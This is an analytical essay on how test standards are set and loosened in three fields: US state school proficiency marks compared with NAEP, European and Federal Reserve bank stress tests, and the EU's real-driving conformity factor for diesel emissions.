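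Wyoming is harder to classify. Its standards appeared to fall in both subjects and both grades, but the state's NAEP coordinator, William Donkersgoed, called the comparison "apples and oranges" because the state had replaced its tests. The old tests held schools to a high standard, with no consequences for missing it. For the new tests, panels of teachers helped define grade-level performance. Using teacher panels is a respectable way to set a pass mark, but the change also fits the theory that a state will give up a demanding standard once schools face consequences for missing it.

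Between 2007 and 2009, according to NCES, states reported changing their tests in 34 cases, counting each grade and subject separately. The standard became stricter in 21 of these cases and easier in only five. If the approaching 2014 deadline had been the main influence, lowering standards should have become more common in those years. From 2005 to 2009 as a whole, however, decreases still outnumbered increases by 40 to 25.

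Of the 40 states that kept comparable tests from 2007 to 2009, between 17 and 22 reported better trends than NAEP showed, depending on grade and subject. The unchanged pass marks in those states were probably becoming easier to reach, as can happen when teachers prepare pupils for the state test.

### The case for marks below NAEP Proficient

A state can have good reasons to set its mark below NAEP Proficient. The Nation's Report Card's *Explore Results for the 2024 NAEP Reading Assessment* warns that this level does not mean grade-level proficiency, and only 31% of fourth graders reached it that year. Carr called it an "aspirational goal" and said that states were more concerned with whether a pupil was ready for the next grade, according to K-12 Dive. James Harvey of the National Superintendents Roundtable, a group of school district leaders, considered it unrealistically high. His organisation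 had estimated that Singapore, South Korea and Japan were the only places where at least half of eighth graders would reach it in mathematics. NAEP's levels also still have trial status by law, although the scores that define them have not changed since the early 1990s.

This defence is stronger because the law required every pupil to pass. If a state had adopted NAEP Proficient as its pass mark, most of its schools would have failed, so choosing a grade-level standard was a defensible trade-off. The defence is weaker for marks below Basic, which NAEP defines as only partial mastery of the necessary skills. It also does not explain why fourth-grade reading should require 73 more points in Massachusetts than in Mississippi.

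States also replace tests for ordinary reasons. In 2026 New Jersey introduced exams that adjust their difficulty to each pupil's answers and follow learning standards updated in 2023, and it set new pass marks for them. More than half of third graders fell short in reading, according to NJ Spotlight News' *Fewer than half of NJ third graders meet reading standards* (2026), which suggests the test is not easy. But state officials warned against comparing the results with earlier years, so the pass rates alone cannot show whether the new mark is higher or lower than the old one, and a state could give the same warning to hide a lower mark.

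### The rise in pass marks after 2013

Most of the very low marks later disappeared. Yee and Cramer give these figures for fourth-grade reading in the 48 states and other jurisdictions with data for all three years:

| | 2013 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark below NAEP Basic | 26 | 1 | 2 |
| Pass mark at the NAEP Proficient level | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Points between highest and lowest mark | 76 | 38 | 49 |

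The preliminary results for 2024 from NCES look similar. Of 193 pass marks across the two grades and two subjects, 8 were below Basic, 150 were in the Basic range and 35 were at the Proficient level. In *Comparing States’ Standards for Proficiency in Math and Reading*, McGrath (2026) made rough estimates from the same 2024 tests and found the lowest marks in Iowa and Virginia, on average 40 points below NAEP Proficient. He also found that marks had tended to fall since 2022, and he thinks this is probably because pupils improved more on the tests their schools cared about than on NAEP.

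### New York, Wisconsin and Oklahoma

FutureEd's *The New NAEP Scores Highlight a Standards Gap in Many States* reports that New York lowered its proficiency marks in 2023 and Wisconsin did in 2024, and that both then announced higher pass rates. Most of Wisconsin's NAEP scores fell in 2024, which suggests that the improvement came from the new marks. The evidence for New York is more mixed because its proficiency rates fell on only half of the NAEP tests.

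The New York State Education Department denies adjusting tests to get the results it wants. In *State Education Department Releases Preliminary Data on English Language Arts*, which announced a significant decline in English scores for some grades in 2026, the department noted that critics had accused it both of making tests easier and of making them harder. Publishing bad results counts in its favour, but it does not show whether the 2023 marks were right. In New York City, reading proficiency rose by seven percentage points in 2025 and fell by six in 2026. Chalkbeat's *NYC's test score tumble* reports that some education advocates have called for an audit of three years of test data.

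Oklahoma's case is the best documented. The state raised its proficiency marks in 2017 to bring them closer to NAEP, as Jennifer Palmer of Oklahoma Watch reports. It lowered them in 2024. Committees of teachers recommended the new marks, and the education department passed them on unchanged to a separate state commission, which approved them without changing them. The state superintendent, Ryan Walters, said he had been determined not to tamper with the process, according to the Sequoyah County Times article *When setting test rigor, Oklahoma education officials wanted to avoid a ‘thumb on the scale’* (2025).

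The department then published the 2024 results without saying that the marks had changed, KGOU (2025) reports. In the past it had disclosed changes that made a large difference. The news outlet Oklahoma Voice obtained the new marks through an open records request, according to KGOU (2024). State records showed that under the old marks, the 2024 results would have been the same as those of 2023 or slightly worse, according to FutureEd. About half of third graders were rated proficient, compared with 28% under the old marks. The new marks are easier to defend because the department followed the teachers' advice, but that does not excuse its failure to disclose the change.

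In 2025 the commission voted unanimously to restore the earlier marks, as News From The States reports. The share of third graders rated proficient fell from 51% to 27%, according to KTOK's *Oklahoma Test Scores Down* (2025). In *Understanding Oklahoma's 2025 Assessment Results* (2025), the state gave alignment with NAEP as one of the reasons and said that the drop did not mean pupils were doing worse.

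The latest NCES mapping would have been a slow and imprecise way to detect these changes. Oklahoma and Wisconsin each had two marks at the Proficient level in 2022 and none in 2024, but part of that fall may come from a difference in method. The full 2022 study allowed for the margin of error in states' favor, and the preliminary 2024 results did not. New York's marks were in the Basic range in both years wherever NCES could compare them, so the mapping does not show that state's change.

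### Whether the comparison raised the marks

Carr told reporters on a media call that states had raised their standards because they could compare themselves with other states, according to K-12 Dive. Oklahoma's experience supports this, since its officials cited the gap with NAEP when they raised the marks in 2017 and again in 2025. But NAEP did not stop the state from lowering them in between, and only a journalist's records request revealed that the 2024 improvement was due to the lower marks.

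The timing of the national rise also suggests that publicity alone was not enough to raise states' marks. NCES published its 2005 comparison in 2007, yet six years later more than half of the states still had fourth-grade reading marks below Basic. Before 2019, nearly all states joined an effort to write common academic standards, and groups of them adopted shared tests, whose marks no single state could set alone. The federal government exempted many states from the 2014 deadline if they adopted more demanding standards, and in 2015 Congress replaced the act. Marks therefore rose while the penalty for having a strict one was shrinking.

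The comparison probably contributed to some of those changes. In 2009 the education secretary, Arne Duncan, cited the NCES findings as proof that states were setting the bar too low and pointed to common standards as a starting point for raising it, Education Week reported. Reformers had evidence from NAEP that states could not easily dismiss, but neither NAEP nor NCES could order a state to change its mark. The fourth-grade reading marks in Virginia and Iowa were below NAEP's Basic level in 2022 and again in 2024.

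The yardstick, NAEP, also depends on people who can withdraw it. *NAEP Civics Tests Could Expand to Offer State-by-State Results* (Sparks, 2026) reports that the Trump administration cut almost the entire staff of NCES in 2025. NAEP's governing board reduced the testing schedule that year, then restored some of the tests in May 2026. NCES did not publish its full comparison of the 2022 marks until February 2026, after Oklahoma had lowered its marks and raised them again.

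## Bank stress tests in Europe and the United States

Bank supervisors have no equivalent of NAEP, which researchers can use to check a state's reading standard, so the main way to check a stress test is to see what later happens to the banks. In Europe, several banks passed the tests of 2010 or 2011 and soon needed public money.

### How a stress test works

In a stress test, supervisors estimate how much each bank would lose in a hypothetical recession and how much capital it would have left. Capital is the money that belongs to a bank's owners rather than to its depositors and lenders, so losses reduce it first. Supervisors express it as a share of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. In the European tests, a bank passed if this ratio stayed above a set threshold.

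Suppose a bank has €9 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 9%. In the test's recession scenario, it loses €6 billion on loans and earns €3 billion from other business, which leaves a ratio of 6%. The pass mark is 5%, so the bank passes. Suppose the bank also owns €10 billion of bonds issued by a government in financial trouble. If the bonds keep their value in the scenario, the ratio is still 6%. If they lose 30% of their value, the ratio drops to 3% and the bank fails. A supervisor can therefore change the result without changing the pass mark, by choosing which assets lose value in the scenario.

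### Europe's test of 2010

In July 2010 the Committee of European Banking Supervisors, an advisory body of national agencies, published test results for individual banks. Investors were worried that some euro area governments might not repay their debts. To pass, a bank needed Tier 1 capital of at least 6% of its risk-weighted assets. Tier 1 capital included some hybrid securities (part debt, part equity). Seven of the 91 banks failed.

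The results calmed markets at first, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Review* (2011), but critics soon objected to the test's settings. No government defaulted in the scenario. Banks had to mark down the government bonds they meant to sell soon (their trading books) but recorded no losses on the much larger amounts they meant to keep (their banking books). National supervisors also defined Tier 1 capital inconsistently, and critics thought the 6% threshold was too easy to reach.

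Two Irish banks passed the stress test, but supervisors later found that they needed much more capital, and the Irish government provided most of it. Ireland asked the EU and the International Monetary Fund for help in November 2010, four months after the test results came out.

The Irish banks seem to have passed in 2010 because the test used a low estimate of loan losses and a loose definition of capital. Its treatment of government bonds probably does not explain the result. When supervisors applied tougher assumptions about the Irish economy and property market in 2011, the banks' loans showed large losses. The European Banking Authority's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011) shows that without new capital, the combined capital ratio of the three Irish banks tested would have fallen from 6.2% to −0.1%.

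### The 2011 test and Dexia

The European Banking Authority (EBA) replaced the committee in January 2011 and published its own results on 15 July. It changed several settings:

| | 2010 test | 2011 test |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | 6% Tier 1 | 5% core Tier 1 |
| EU output in the imagined recession | 3 points below forecast | 4 points below forecast |
| Government bonds in the banking book | No losses | Some money set aside for possible default |
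| Rise in banks' borrowing costs | Not included | Included |
| Banks that failed | 7 of 91 | 8 of 90 |

The pass mark was a lower number in 2011, but it applied to core Tier 1 capital, which leaves out most hybrid securities. A bank with a Tier 1 ratio of 6.5%, including 2 percentage points of hybrids that core Tier 1 excludes, would have passed under the 2010 definition but failed under the 2011 one, because its ratio would have dropped to 4.5%.

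The 2011 test was stricter overall than the 2010 test, although accounts disagree about whether its recession scenario was milder. The official figures show that the 2011 scenario was harsher relative to the forecast and included loan losses at the 2009 level for two years in a row. But a gap from the forecast doesn't measure how deep a recession is. If the forecast had improved by one point between the tests, a gap of 4 points in 2011 would describe the same recession as a gap of 3 points in 2010. This may be why some writers considered the 2011 scenario milder.

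The test still did not include a government default. The EBA told banks to assume that rating agencies had downgraded governments without a top credit rating, and that a default would cost 40% of a bond's value. If a downgrade implied a one-in-ten chance of default, for example, a bank would set aside 4% of what it had lent, while an actual default would have cost it 40%.

Both Belgian banks in the test finished with ratios above 10%. One of them, Dexia, finished at 10.4%, more than twice the pass mark. About twelve weeks later, on 10 October 2011, Belgium, France and Luxembourg decided to restructure Dexia and guarantee up to €90 billion of loans, according to the Italian news site FIRSTonline.

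A higher pass mark would hardly have helped. In the European Banking Authority (EBA)'s tables, 72 of the 90 banks finished below 10%, so a mark high enough to fail Dexia would have failed at least four-fifths of the others. The test's treatment of government bonds better explains why Dexia passed. At the end of 2011 the EBA published figures that valued these bonds at market prices, which exposed Dexia's weakness. The test also left out liquidity, a bank's ability to find cash when its lenders want their money back.

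The EBA knew about the gap in its scenario. It explained in its report that the scenario was in line with the EU's commitment to prevent any member state from defaulting, and warned that getting every bank above 5% was "necessary but not sufficient". It later argued that it could not have marked down Dexia's bonds without contradicting the governments' public statements. The gap is therefore unlikely to have been an honest error, and lobbying by banks isn't needed to explain it. It is best described as a trade-off that governments imposed on the EBA and the EBA disclosed. The EBA also published each bank's holdings of government debt, so investors could work out how a default would affect it.

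The low number of failures is also weak evidence of leniency because the prospect of a public test had encouraged banks to become safer, which was the test's purpose. Twenty banks would have failed based on their balance sheets at the end of 2010. The EBA let them count capital raised by the end of April 2011, and they raised about €50 billion, a third of it from governments. All three Irish banks then passed.

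National supervisors were less eager to see failures. Supervisors of the eight banks that failed said publicly that the banks would have passed if the EBA had counted certain reserves and later capital measures. A German bank withdrew late in the process after the EBA refused to count some of its capital. The Reserve Bank of Australia notes that the German bank would also have failed, and its withdrawal is why the results cover 90 banks instead of 91.

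### The auditors' findings

In 2014, the European Court of Auditors found serious flaws in the method of the 2011 test. Other banks besides Dexia had passed it and later needed help. Bankia, a Spanish bank heavily exposed to property, finished at 5.4%. Spain nationalised it in May 2012, and the bank asked for €19 billion. It revised its 2011 accounts from a profit of €309 million to a loss of €4.3 billion. The Netherlands nationalised SNS Bank, which had finished at 7%, in early 2013. Slovenia's government put about €2.4 billion into two banks in which the test had found no shortfall.

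Bankia's accounts suggest that a stress test also depends on accurate starting data, because the pass mark and the hypothetical recession cannot correct errors in it. The banks did the calculations from their own records, and supervisors then reviewed them. Nobody had first done an asset quality review, in which examiners check whether loans are worth what the bank claims. If a bank's accounts hide old losses, the test will still give a reassuring result, even with a severe recession.

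A pass mark of 6% would have failed Bankia and the 15 other banks that scored between 5% and 6%. To fail SNS, the pass mark would have had to be above 7%, which at least 42 of the 90 banks would have missed. With better data, the test would have identified weak banks while failing fewer sound ones.

A test that Spain commissioned in 2012 estimated that 14 Spanish banking groups would need €60 billion of capital in a bad scenario. A year earlier, the EBA had found a shortfall of €2.5 billion across all 90 European banks it tested. The difference gives some idea of how much the EBA had missed, though part of it may reflect a worsening crisis.

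The European Court of Auditors' *European banking supervision taking shape* (2014) found that the EBA had too little legal power and too few staff for the 2011 test. The EBA replied that it had met its objectives within those limits. It blamed the design of the monetary union, which had no integrated supervisor and no common financial safety net. It also pointed out that the starting data for Bankia and SNS had not gone through an asset quality review. But the auditors credited the tests with prompting many banks to raise capital, according to Mondo Visione, a financial news service.

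In 2019 the European Court of Auditors criticised the EU's 2018 bank stress test for simulating shocks milder than those of the 2008 crisis, as EUbusiness' *EU bank stress test too feeble* reports. The scenarios were also less severe for countries with weaker economies and more vulnerable financial systems. The court's report, *EU-wide stress tests for banks* (2019), found that the test left out certain risky banks and did not set a minimum severity for every country. A bank in a weak economy could therefore pass because the test simulated only a mild recession there.

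Neven Mates, who was responsible for the audit, said that representatives of national supervisors made the key decisions at the EBA. These representatives were setting a test for banks they supervised at home, much as American states set the tests by which the federal government judged their schools. This gave them a motive to be lenient, but it doesn't show that they were. The auditors recommended minimum stress levels for the EU as a whole, according to Portfolio Adviser. The EBA said the report contained useful ideas. It defended its methods but said it would reconsider how it chose banks.

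### Why publishing a failure is dangerous

A bank that fails a stress test may lose its funding overnight. Banks lend for years with money that depositors and other lenders can withdraw much sooner, so even a sound bank cannot repay everyone at once. If a supervisor announces that a bank has failed the test, lenders have reason to withdraw their money before others do. Such a run can destroy a bank that would otherwise have survived, and frightened lenders may then pull out of similar banks too.

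Supervisors have a respectable reason to make a published stress test easier than a confidential one. The Reserve Bank of Australia explains that supervisors usually keep results confidential so they can try out severe scenarios without alarming people about unlikely events. Published tests generally use less extreme scenarios. But investors want reassurance during a crisis, and a test that is too mild to fail weak banks can't reassure them for long.

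The first American test, in 2009, avoided much of this problem because the government had money ready for banks that failed, which made it less risky for supervisors to fail them. Barr (2025) recalled in a speech, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, that 10 of the 19 banks tested had to raise a combined $75 billion, and that 9 of the 10 found private investors within six months. Michael Barr, now a governor of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, was at the Treasury during the test, so he has an interest in its reputation. Still, his view that a government backstop played a big role in the test's success is consistent with the EBA's regret that it had no common backstop.

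### The Federal Reserve opens its test

In 2020 the Fed replaced the single pass mark in its stress tests with a separate requirement for each bank, the stress capital buffer, which the bank must hold on top of the basic minimum. The buffer equals the fall in the bank's capital ratio during the test plus a year of planned dividends, and it cannot go below 2.5%. If the ratio falls by 3.5 points and dividends come to 0.5 points, the buffer is 4%. If the bank gets the projected fall down to 2.5 points with the same dividends, the buffer is 3%. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets can then hold $10 billion less capital, so small details of the Fed's models are worth a lot of money to banks.

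Bank trade associations wanted the Fed to reveal its stress test models and let them comment. On 23 December 2024 the Fed promised to do so, but the associations sued the next day. Ten months later the Fed proposed to publish the models, its framework for designing scenarios and the scenarios for the 2026 test.

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argued for the change in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Bowman, 2025). She objected that requirements swung unreasonably from year to year and that banks had no meaningful way to appeal. She expected public comment to make the models more reliable and banks' planning easier. She also regretted that the Fed had acted only when a lawsuit became inevitable. Her case is strongest on due process, because a bank forced to hold billions more than it should can't show where a hidden formula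 went wrong.

Barr voted against the proposal. In a speech the previous month, he had compared full disclosure to handing out the questions before an exam, and gave an example of how banks might take advantage. In the late 2010s, some banks bought "macro hedges", cheap short-term contracts that paid out in a deep recession resembling the Fed's scenario. These cut projected losses by billions of dollars at some banks, but gave little protection because renewing them in a real downturn would have become far too expensive. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice. The banks had done this without seeing the full models, so secrecy had not stopped them from tailoring their holdings to the test.

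Barr (2025) said in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that if the Fed published its stress test models, banks would move into assets whose risk the models underestimated. If many did so, they would all be exposed to the same mistake. Banks might also copy the Fed's models instead of investing in their own risk management. If every large change needed public comment, the models would fall behind new products. Publication would also be hard to reverse, because banks would still know how the published models worked.

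Another objection was that the package made the models milder as well as public. Barr calculated that the new models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 tests, or roughly $115 billion. The Fed expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of this, but Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the model would rely on banks' own estimates. In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), critics cite a smaller net figure from the Fed, a rise of 0.29 percentage points. The disputed revenue model presumably accounts for most of the difference.

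Both Barr and the letter cite the stress tests that a federal office ran on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant mortgage companies, starting in 2002. The law required the office to disclose its models and scenarios in full. Both companies passed, but in September 2008 the government took control of them, and their rescue cost $187.5 billion. The letter describes the tests as stagnant and based on stale assumptions. The case is therefore good evidence that a published test can go out of date, but weaker evidence that the companies exploited the disclosures.

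### The decisions of 2026

The Federal Reserve (2026) approved the year's scenarios on 4 February 2026, largely unchanged from the drafts. Unemployment would peak at 10%, house prices would fall by about 30% and commercial property prices by 39%. Barr had called the draft scenario one of the less stressful in the test's history, and 10% is the lowest peak unemployment rate that the Fed's design rules normally allow. The Fed also voted to keep banks' existing buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that took account of public comments. Bowman said the delay would give the Fed time to correct any deficiencies.

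Governor Lisa Cook supported the freeze for a different reason. The Fed had published the draft scenarios before the date on which it would examine banks' balance sheets. In *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Cook (2026) said this might give banks "a window to change their answers". With buffers frozen, better results would not lower a bank's buffer that year. Barr dissented from both decisions. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) objected that the freeze left buffers at outdated levels and that other changes to the models had made the test milder.

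Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Fed adopted the final stress test rules on 30 September by six votes to one. The rules closely follow the 2025 proposals, according to *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, published by the Brazilian news site TNOnline. Each year the Fed will invite comment on its scenarios and on any material changes to its models. It expects the rules to have no material effect on the total capital that banks must hold.

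One change makes the test stricter for banks with large trading businesses. The Fed will test these banks against two market shocks a year and count the larger loss, so hedging against only one shock will help them less.

From 2028 the Fed will also average each bank's two latest results, which steadies the buffer. If a bank's results in three successive years are x₁, x₂ and x₃, its average moves from (x₁ + x₂)/2 to (x₂ + x₃)/2, a change of (x₃ − x₁)/2. When results vary independently by similar amounts each year, such changes are typically half as large as those between single results. The Fed expects about the same reduction, 50%, from the package as a whole. However, averaging delays the buffer's response when a bank takes on more risk. If the bank's projected loss jumps from 3 points to 5, the average used to set its buffer rises only to 4 in the first year.

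Barr was the only dissenter, and he again warned that the test would no longer assess large banks' capital effectively. The banking groups have since dropped their lawsuit (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*). That suggests they got much of what they wanted, but they had asked for both fair procedure and lower requirements, and a settlement like this would satisfy either aim. The first buffers under the new rules are due in 2027, so nobody can yet measure their effect.

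### A test open to challenge or a test that banks cannot rehearse

Public comment may weaken a test even if every correction is right. Suppose a model contains ten errors that make banks look riskier than they are and ten of the same size that make them look safer. The banks find all twenty but report only the ten that cost them money. The Fed fixes those ten, so every remaining error favours the banks. Barr calls this a one-way ratchet. Academics or consumer groups could report the other ten, but they have less data and much less to gain.

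Keeping the models secret leaves all twenty errors in place. The errors may cancel out across the industry, but a bank harmed by several of them still has a fair complaint. The Fed could pay independent reviewers to look for errors in both directions. That would answer part of Bowman's case without making the models public, but it would not give a bank the right to see and contest the formula that sets its own requirement.

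As a partial compromise, the Fed can publish the scenarios after the date of the balance sheets it tests, so that banks cannot rearrange their assets to suit that year's test. Banks could still move gradually into assets whose risk a known model underestimates, as long as the model stays in use.

Barr would separate the test from capital requirements, which would remove banks' main reason to rehearse for it. The Fed would set buffers by fixed rules and use the tests to look for weaknesses, with several scenarios that it would not have to reveal beforehand. He thinks this would also remove the legal case for publishing the scenarios. The drawback is that requirements would fit each bank's risks less closely, and a bad result would no longer automatically raise a bank's buffer. Cook has proposed a more limited version, which would keep the regular test and add exploratory scenarios that do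 not directly affect requirements.

Preparing for a test can also make a bank safer. European banks that raised capital before the 2011 test improved their scores this way, but American banks that bought macro hedges scored better without becoming much safer. Publishing a pass mark and a definition of capital carries little risk if banks can meet them only by holding more real capital. Publishing the exact recession scenario is riskier, because a bank can then buy protection against that recession and remain exposed to others.

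## The European road test for diesel emissions

Carmakers can prepare for a test whose conditions they know in advance. Until 2017 the European Union checked the exhaust of new cars only in a laboratory, where each car ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Many diesel cars passed and then emitted several times the legal limit on the road. The EU responded by adding a road test, but it let cars exceed the legal limit in that test.

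### Why the EU added a road test

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the airways and help to form smog. A 2007 law limited these emissions from new diesel cars to 180 milligrams per kilometre (mg/km) from 2009 and to 80 mg/km from 2014, under the Euro 6 standard. The law required cars to comply "in normal use", but the European Parliament's *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017) explains that the laboratory test was last updated in 1997 and used low speeds and light engine loads at 20 to 30°C. Manufacturers could set a car's pollution controls to work well in those conditions and less well in others.

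The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, fitted cars with portable instruments and drove them on ordinary roads. In 2010 it reported that diesel cars emitted on average two to four times the limit. The gap widened as the limits fell. *Framework for the assessment of PEMS (Portable Emissions Measurement Systems) uncertainty* (Giechaskiel, Clairotte and colleagues, 2018) reports that the first Euro 6 diesels typically emitted three to seven times the limit.

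The 2007 law also required the Commission, the EU's executive, to change the test if it no longer reflected real driving. In January 2011 the Commission set up a working group, which planned to have a road test ready when the Euro 6 limits took effect. More than half of the participants came from carmakers and the rest of the motor industry. The European Parliament's inquiry found that these industry participants kept reopening questions the group had already settled. By the summer of 2015 the EU had a procedure for the road test but had not set an emissions limit for it.

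That September, American regulators accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised the laboratory test and turned on the full pollution controls only during the test. Most other diesel cars also polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. The scandal put pressure on EU governments to agree quickly on a limit for the road test.

### How the conformity factor works

The limit in the road test is the legal limit multiplied by a "conformity factor":

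road limit = conformity factor × 80 mg/km

With a factor of 1, a car would have to meet the same limit on the road as in the laboratory. The EU instead chose 2.1 for new models from September 2017, which allowed 168 mg/km, and 1.5 from January 2020, which would have allowed 120 mg/km.

Supporters of a factor above 1 gave two reasons. Portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory equipment, so a car that meets the limit might fail because of a bad reading. Manufacturers also said they needed time to redesign their cars. Only the first reason concerns measurement error, which scientists can estimate.

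The Joint Research Centre (JRC) estimated the road test's measurement error in its *Preliminary Uncertainty assessment* (2015), which it presented on 1 October, four weeks before governments voted. It put the error at 8% for gas concentration, 4% for exhaust flow and 4% for distance. Independent errors partly cancel out, so the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, √(8² + 4² + 4²), or about 10%. Laboratory equipment has an error of about 3%, which the legal limit already takes into account, so the extra error was 7 percentage points. The JRC added up to 3 points for signals slightly out of step with one another and up to 20 for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy during a trip.

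The total measurement error was at most 30%, or about 24 mg/km at the legal limit of 80 mg/km, which supports a pass threshold of 1.3 times the limit, or 104 mg/km. A car that emits 80 mg/km could then pass even if the equipment measured 24 mg/km too high. But a car that emits 128 mg/km could also pass if the equipment measured 24 mg/km too low.

The JRC pointed out that a road test can also be wrong in the manufacturer's favour. A single trip covers only some of the conditions in which people drive, so a dirty car may pass on an easy route. The JRC suggested that regulators could lower the factor to compensate. The final rule made no such reduction, although it included an allowance for errors that might fail a clean car.

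### How governments arrived at 2.1 and 1.5

The European Commission's *RDE 2nd regulatory package*, a note dated 23 October 2015, proposed a factor of 1.6 from September 2017 and 1.2 from September 2019. Only the 0.2 in the second figure was for measurement error, so the higher first figure already gave manufacturers some extra time. The 0.2 was smaller than the JRC's maximum allowance for error.

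The decision belonged to the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, where officials from the member states vote on the Commission's detailed rules. The figures below come from the governments' statements to the committee and a paper by the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA). The resulting road limits, in mg/km, are in brackets.

| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1.4 (112) | 1.18 (94) |
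| European Commission | 1.6 (128) | 1.2 (96) |
| Spain | 2.3 (184) | 1.6 (128) |
| Italy | 2.5 (200) | 1.4 (112) |
| Romania | 2.8 (224) | 1.8 (144) |
| ACEA | above 2.5 (200) | about 1.8 (144) |
| Adopted | 2.1 (168) | 1.5 (120) |

Some governments based their figures on measurement error. Germany asked for 1.4 in the second step because the Commission had mentioned a maximum error of 30 mg/km. Denmark also relied on the Commission's technical data. Spain instead justified its figures by the risk to its economy. It pointed out that 31 of the 43 models built there came with a diesel engine, and that strict rules could destroy skilled jobs.

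ACEA warned that a factor of 1.6 would force about 80% of current diesel models off the market. Germany cited a Commission estimate of around 10% for factors between 1.6 and 2.2, and the Czech government cited industry estimates of 10 to 30%. With forecasts so far apart, governments had little reliable evidence of how many models each factor would force off the market.

Parts of the Czech and Spanish submissions match ACEA's paper almost word for word. The Czech letter has the same sentence about one type of catalyst's share of the diesel market, and the Spanish one has the same sentence about the van market. This shows that the industry's arguments reached the committee through governments. The governments might have voted the same way without them, because countries that build diesel cars had their own reasons to protect the industry.

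The committee met on 28 October. According to the European Commission's *Final minutes of the 51st meeting of the Technical Committee* (2015), Ireland, Portugal, Malta and several others supported the Commission's proposal, but many governments wanted higher factors. The chairman suggested 2.1 and then 1.5 as a compromise. The compromise failed to win a majority because most governments found even these figures too strict.

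The Commission then offered a revised text that kept the factor of 2.1 for the first step. For the second step, it replaced the factor of 1.5 with a factor of 1.0 and a "measurement tolerance" of 0.5, which it would review every year. It also agreed to keep manufacturers' emission control strategies confidential and restored a results-adjustment formula that several governments and the industry wanted. The committee approved this version. Compared with the Commission's original proposal, existing models got an extra year to meet the first step, and the second step began four months later.

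### Measurement error and extra time

The 168 mg/km allowed in the first step has four parts. The legal limit accounts for 80 mg/km, and the JRC's maximum estimate of error supports another 24. A further 16 brings the total to 120, the limit for the second step. The remaining 48 gave manufacturers time to meet that second limit.

Whether measurement error justified the disputed 16 mg/km depends on the engine and on how the instruments drift. Giechaskiel and colleagues point out that the JRC's 2015 estimate covered engines of 1.2 to 3.0 litres and assumed that drift builds up gradually. The error could exceed 30% in cars with larger engines, or if an instrument drifts by the maximum amount at the start of a trip. They therefore call the tolerance of 0.5 a conservative estimate. They worked for the Commission and published this defence three years after the vote. Their paper shows that the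 0.5 figure was defensible, but the minutes suggest that it began as a compromise and became a measurement tolerance later the same day.

The regulation made it fairly clear that the 48 mg/km had nothing to do with the instruments. It defined the 0.5 as a margin for the extra uncertainty of portable equipment (Bobek, 2021, *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek delivered on 10 June 2021*). The factor of 2.1 was a temporary exception available at a manufacturer's request.

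Manufacturers had a reasonable case for a transition period. They had designed their cars to pass a different test, and ACEA said they would have to finalise designs for September 2017 by the second half of 2016. Even Belgium, which supported the Commission's dates, thought manufacturers needed five years to make every new car comply. But they had known about the 80 mg/km limit since 2007, and the law had always required cars to meet it in normal use. The European Parliament's inquiry concluded that suitable technology was available when the limit took effect and that some manufacturers had chosen cheaper systems. *The European Real-Driving Emissions Regulation* (2015), from the clean-transport research group ICCT, adds that some Euro 6 diesels already had low emissions on the road. A generous factor put the companies that had paid for better controls at a disadvantage.

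The inquiry's report also calls the conformity factors "not justifiable from a technical perspective", which overstates the case. It cites cars that emitted less than the limit, but these show only that manufacturers could comply, not that the portable instruments were accurate. The inquiry had better evidence for its claim that the factors reflected demands for leniency as well as measurement error. It named 11 member states that had strongly opposed the Commission's stricter proposal, and found that some governments had taken one position in public and another in the committee. Parliament shares some of the responsibility, because it could have blocked the regulation but did not.

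The best defence of the factor is that even 168 mg/km was far below what cars were emitting. The European Commission (2015) put the average discrepancy at the time at 400%, so a car that met the limit of 80 mg/km in the laboratory would emit about 400 on the road. The campaign group Transport & Environment reported in *Proceed and adopt the second RDE package in November 2015* (2015) that only one Euro 6 diesel in ten met the 80 mg/km limit on the road. DieselNet's *EU court rejects “excessively high” RDE NOx limits* (2018) argues that an emission limit has no meaning apart from its test, and that 168 on the road was much harder to achieve than 80 in the laboratory. Manufacturers had to improve their catalysts or fit new ones. The rule was therefore stricter than previous practice, but cars could still pass while emitting twice the legal limit.

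### The two court rulings

Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factor in court. The cities restricted traffic to reduce air pollution, and argued that EU law prevented them from keeping out cars that had passed the new test. According to *Cities' Legal Actions in the EU* (Tatì, 2019), the Commission replied that the factors were "merely statistical and technical corrective elements".

The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, ruled for the cities in December 2018. According to its press release, *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris* (2018), the 80 mg/km limit was an essential part of the 2007 law and applied to real driving, so the Commission had no power to change it through a rule about testing. The court left open whether technical problems might justify some adjustment, but held that with a difference this large, nobody could tell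 whether a car met the Euro 6 standard. For example, a car with a reading of 160 mg/km would pass in the first step. Even if the instrument overstated its emissions by 24 mg/km, the car would really be emitting 136 mg/km, still above the limit.

The court kept the factors in force for up to a year after any failed appeal, to give the EU time to change the law. Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed, with support from ACEA, so the annulment never took effect.

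On 13 January 2022 the Court of Justice, the higher court, overturned the ruling. Bion reports in *Court rules inadmissible action of three European capitals against EU law* that it held that the regulation governed the sale of cars and not their later use on the road. The cities were therefore not directly concerned and had no right to bring the case. Bobek, an advocate general who advised the court, had thought they did, though for different reasons from the General Court's. The Court of Justice did not decide whether the factor was lawful.

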